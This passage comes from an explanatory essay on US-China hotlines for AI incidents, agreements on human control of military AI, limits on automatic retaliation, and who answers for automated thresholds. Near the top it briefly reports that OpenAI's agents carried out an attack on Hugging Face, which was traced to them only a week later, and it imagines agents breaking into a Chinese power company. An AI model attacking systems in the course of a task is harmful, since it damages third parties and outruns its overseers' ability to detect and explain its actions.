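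A hotline works only as fast as the people using it can find out what happened. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company, American officials could not have explained the attack on the day it happened. They could have said they were investigating, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

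A hotline also works only if the other side answers. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A hotline could not interrupt the imagined flash war, in which 20 rounds of fire took 80 seconds, but it might influence what the two governments did afterwards.

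Earlier attempts at a US-China channel for AI made slow progress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and steered the talks to export controls. Presidents Biden and Xi still agreed that November that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

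In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The agreement left the details open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on which ones to share. The Brookings Institution's Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

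Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said each side should be able to send prompt warnings. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but by early December there was no public sign that the channel was working. Their next meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

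By the American account, the Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

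Even if both countries keep to this understanding, it may not cover a flash war, because a patrol boat returning fire or software blocking a foreign server is not a major operation. A more useful rule would limit what software may do in response to an apparent attack. Baptista and Chen report that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution has proposed that only people should start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Software could still defend its own network by disconnecting machines and blocking traffic. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the term for different amounts of automation.

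Limits on automatic retaliation can help even if only one side adopts them. Suppose that in the earlier example of escalating fire, the more restrained side lowers its response from 0.9 to 0.7 times the force it detects, while the other stays at 1.3. Each round then multiplies the force by

**0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91**

With the limit, the force falls to about 15% of its starting level after 20 rounds, instead of growing to 23 times that level. However, the restrained side takes more fire than it returns, and an enemy that learns of the limit may be encouraged to attack deliberately. A government might therefore keep the limit for small exchanges and require an officer to approve anything larger.

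### Who sets the limits and answers for them

When software acts by itself, whoever set its thresholds made the important decisions, possibly months earlier. In US share trading it is fairly clear who sets them, because the exchanges and their regulatory body write the rules for market-wide halts and submit them to the SEC for approval. The firms that helped review the 2020 halts also trade in the market, but anyone can read the rules and the reasons for them.

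In a company, the threshold may depend on whose job is at risk. A security manager who will be blamed for a missed intrusion has a reason to let the software stop almost anything, while a factory manager who will be blamed for lost production wants it to stop very little. Booz Allen advises senior leaders to define the authority for automated actions and agree on how much disruption they will accept, according to ExecutiveBiz. They should probably also say who may lift a stop, because staff who are afraid of wrongly declaring an isolated machine safe may leave it idle for days.

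Responsibility is harder to assign when a supplier controls the software. CrowdStrike chose how to release its update, but its customers bore most of the costs. Delta Air Lines sued it in October 2024, claiming losses of about $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped what it could owe. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's case proceed. Contracts that limit a supplier's liability give it less reason to spend money on safer releases, but customers can ask for staged updates before they sign.

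Armed forces face the same problem with less outside scrutiny. If an automatic system fires on a ferry, investigators will find an officer on duty who had seconds to act, and an official who had plenty of time to question the firing rule before approving it. Legal oversight duties mostly concern what the officer can do. To hold the official to account, investigators would also need a record of who approved the rule and what tests they relied on.
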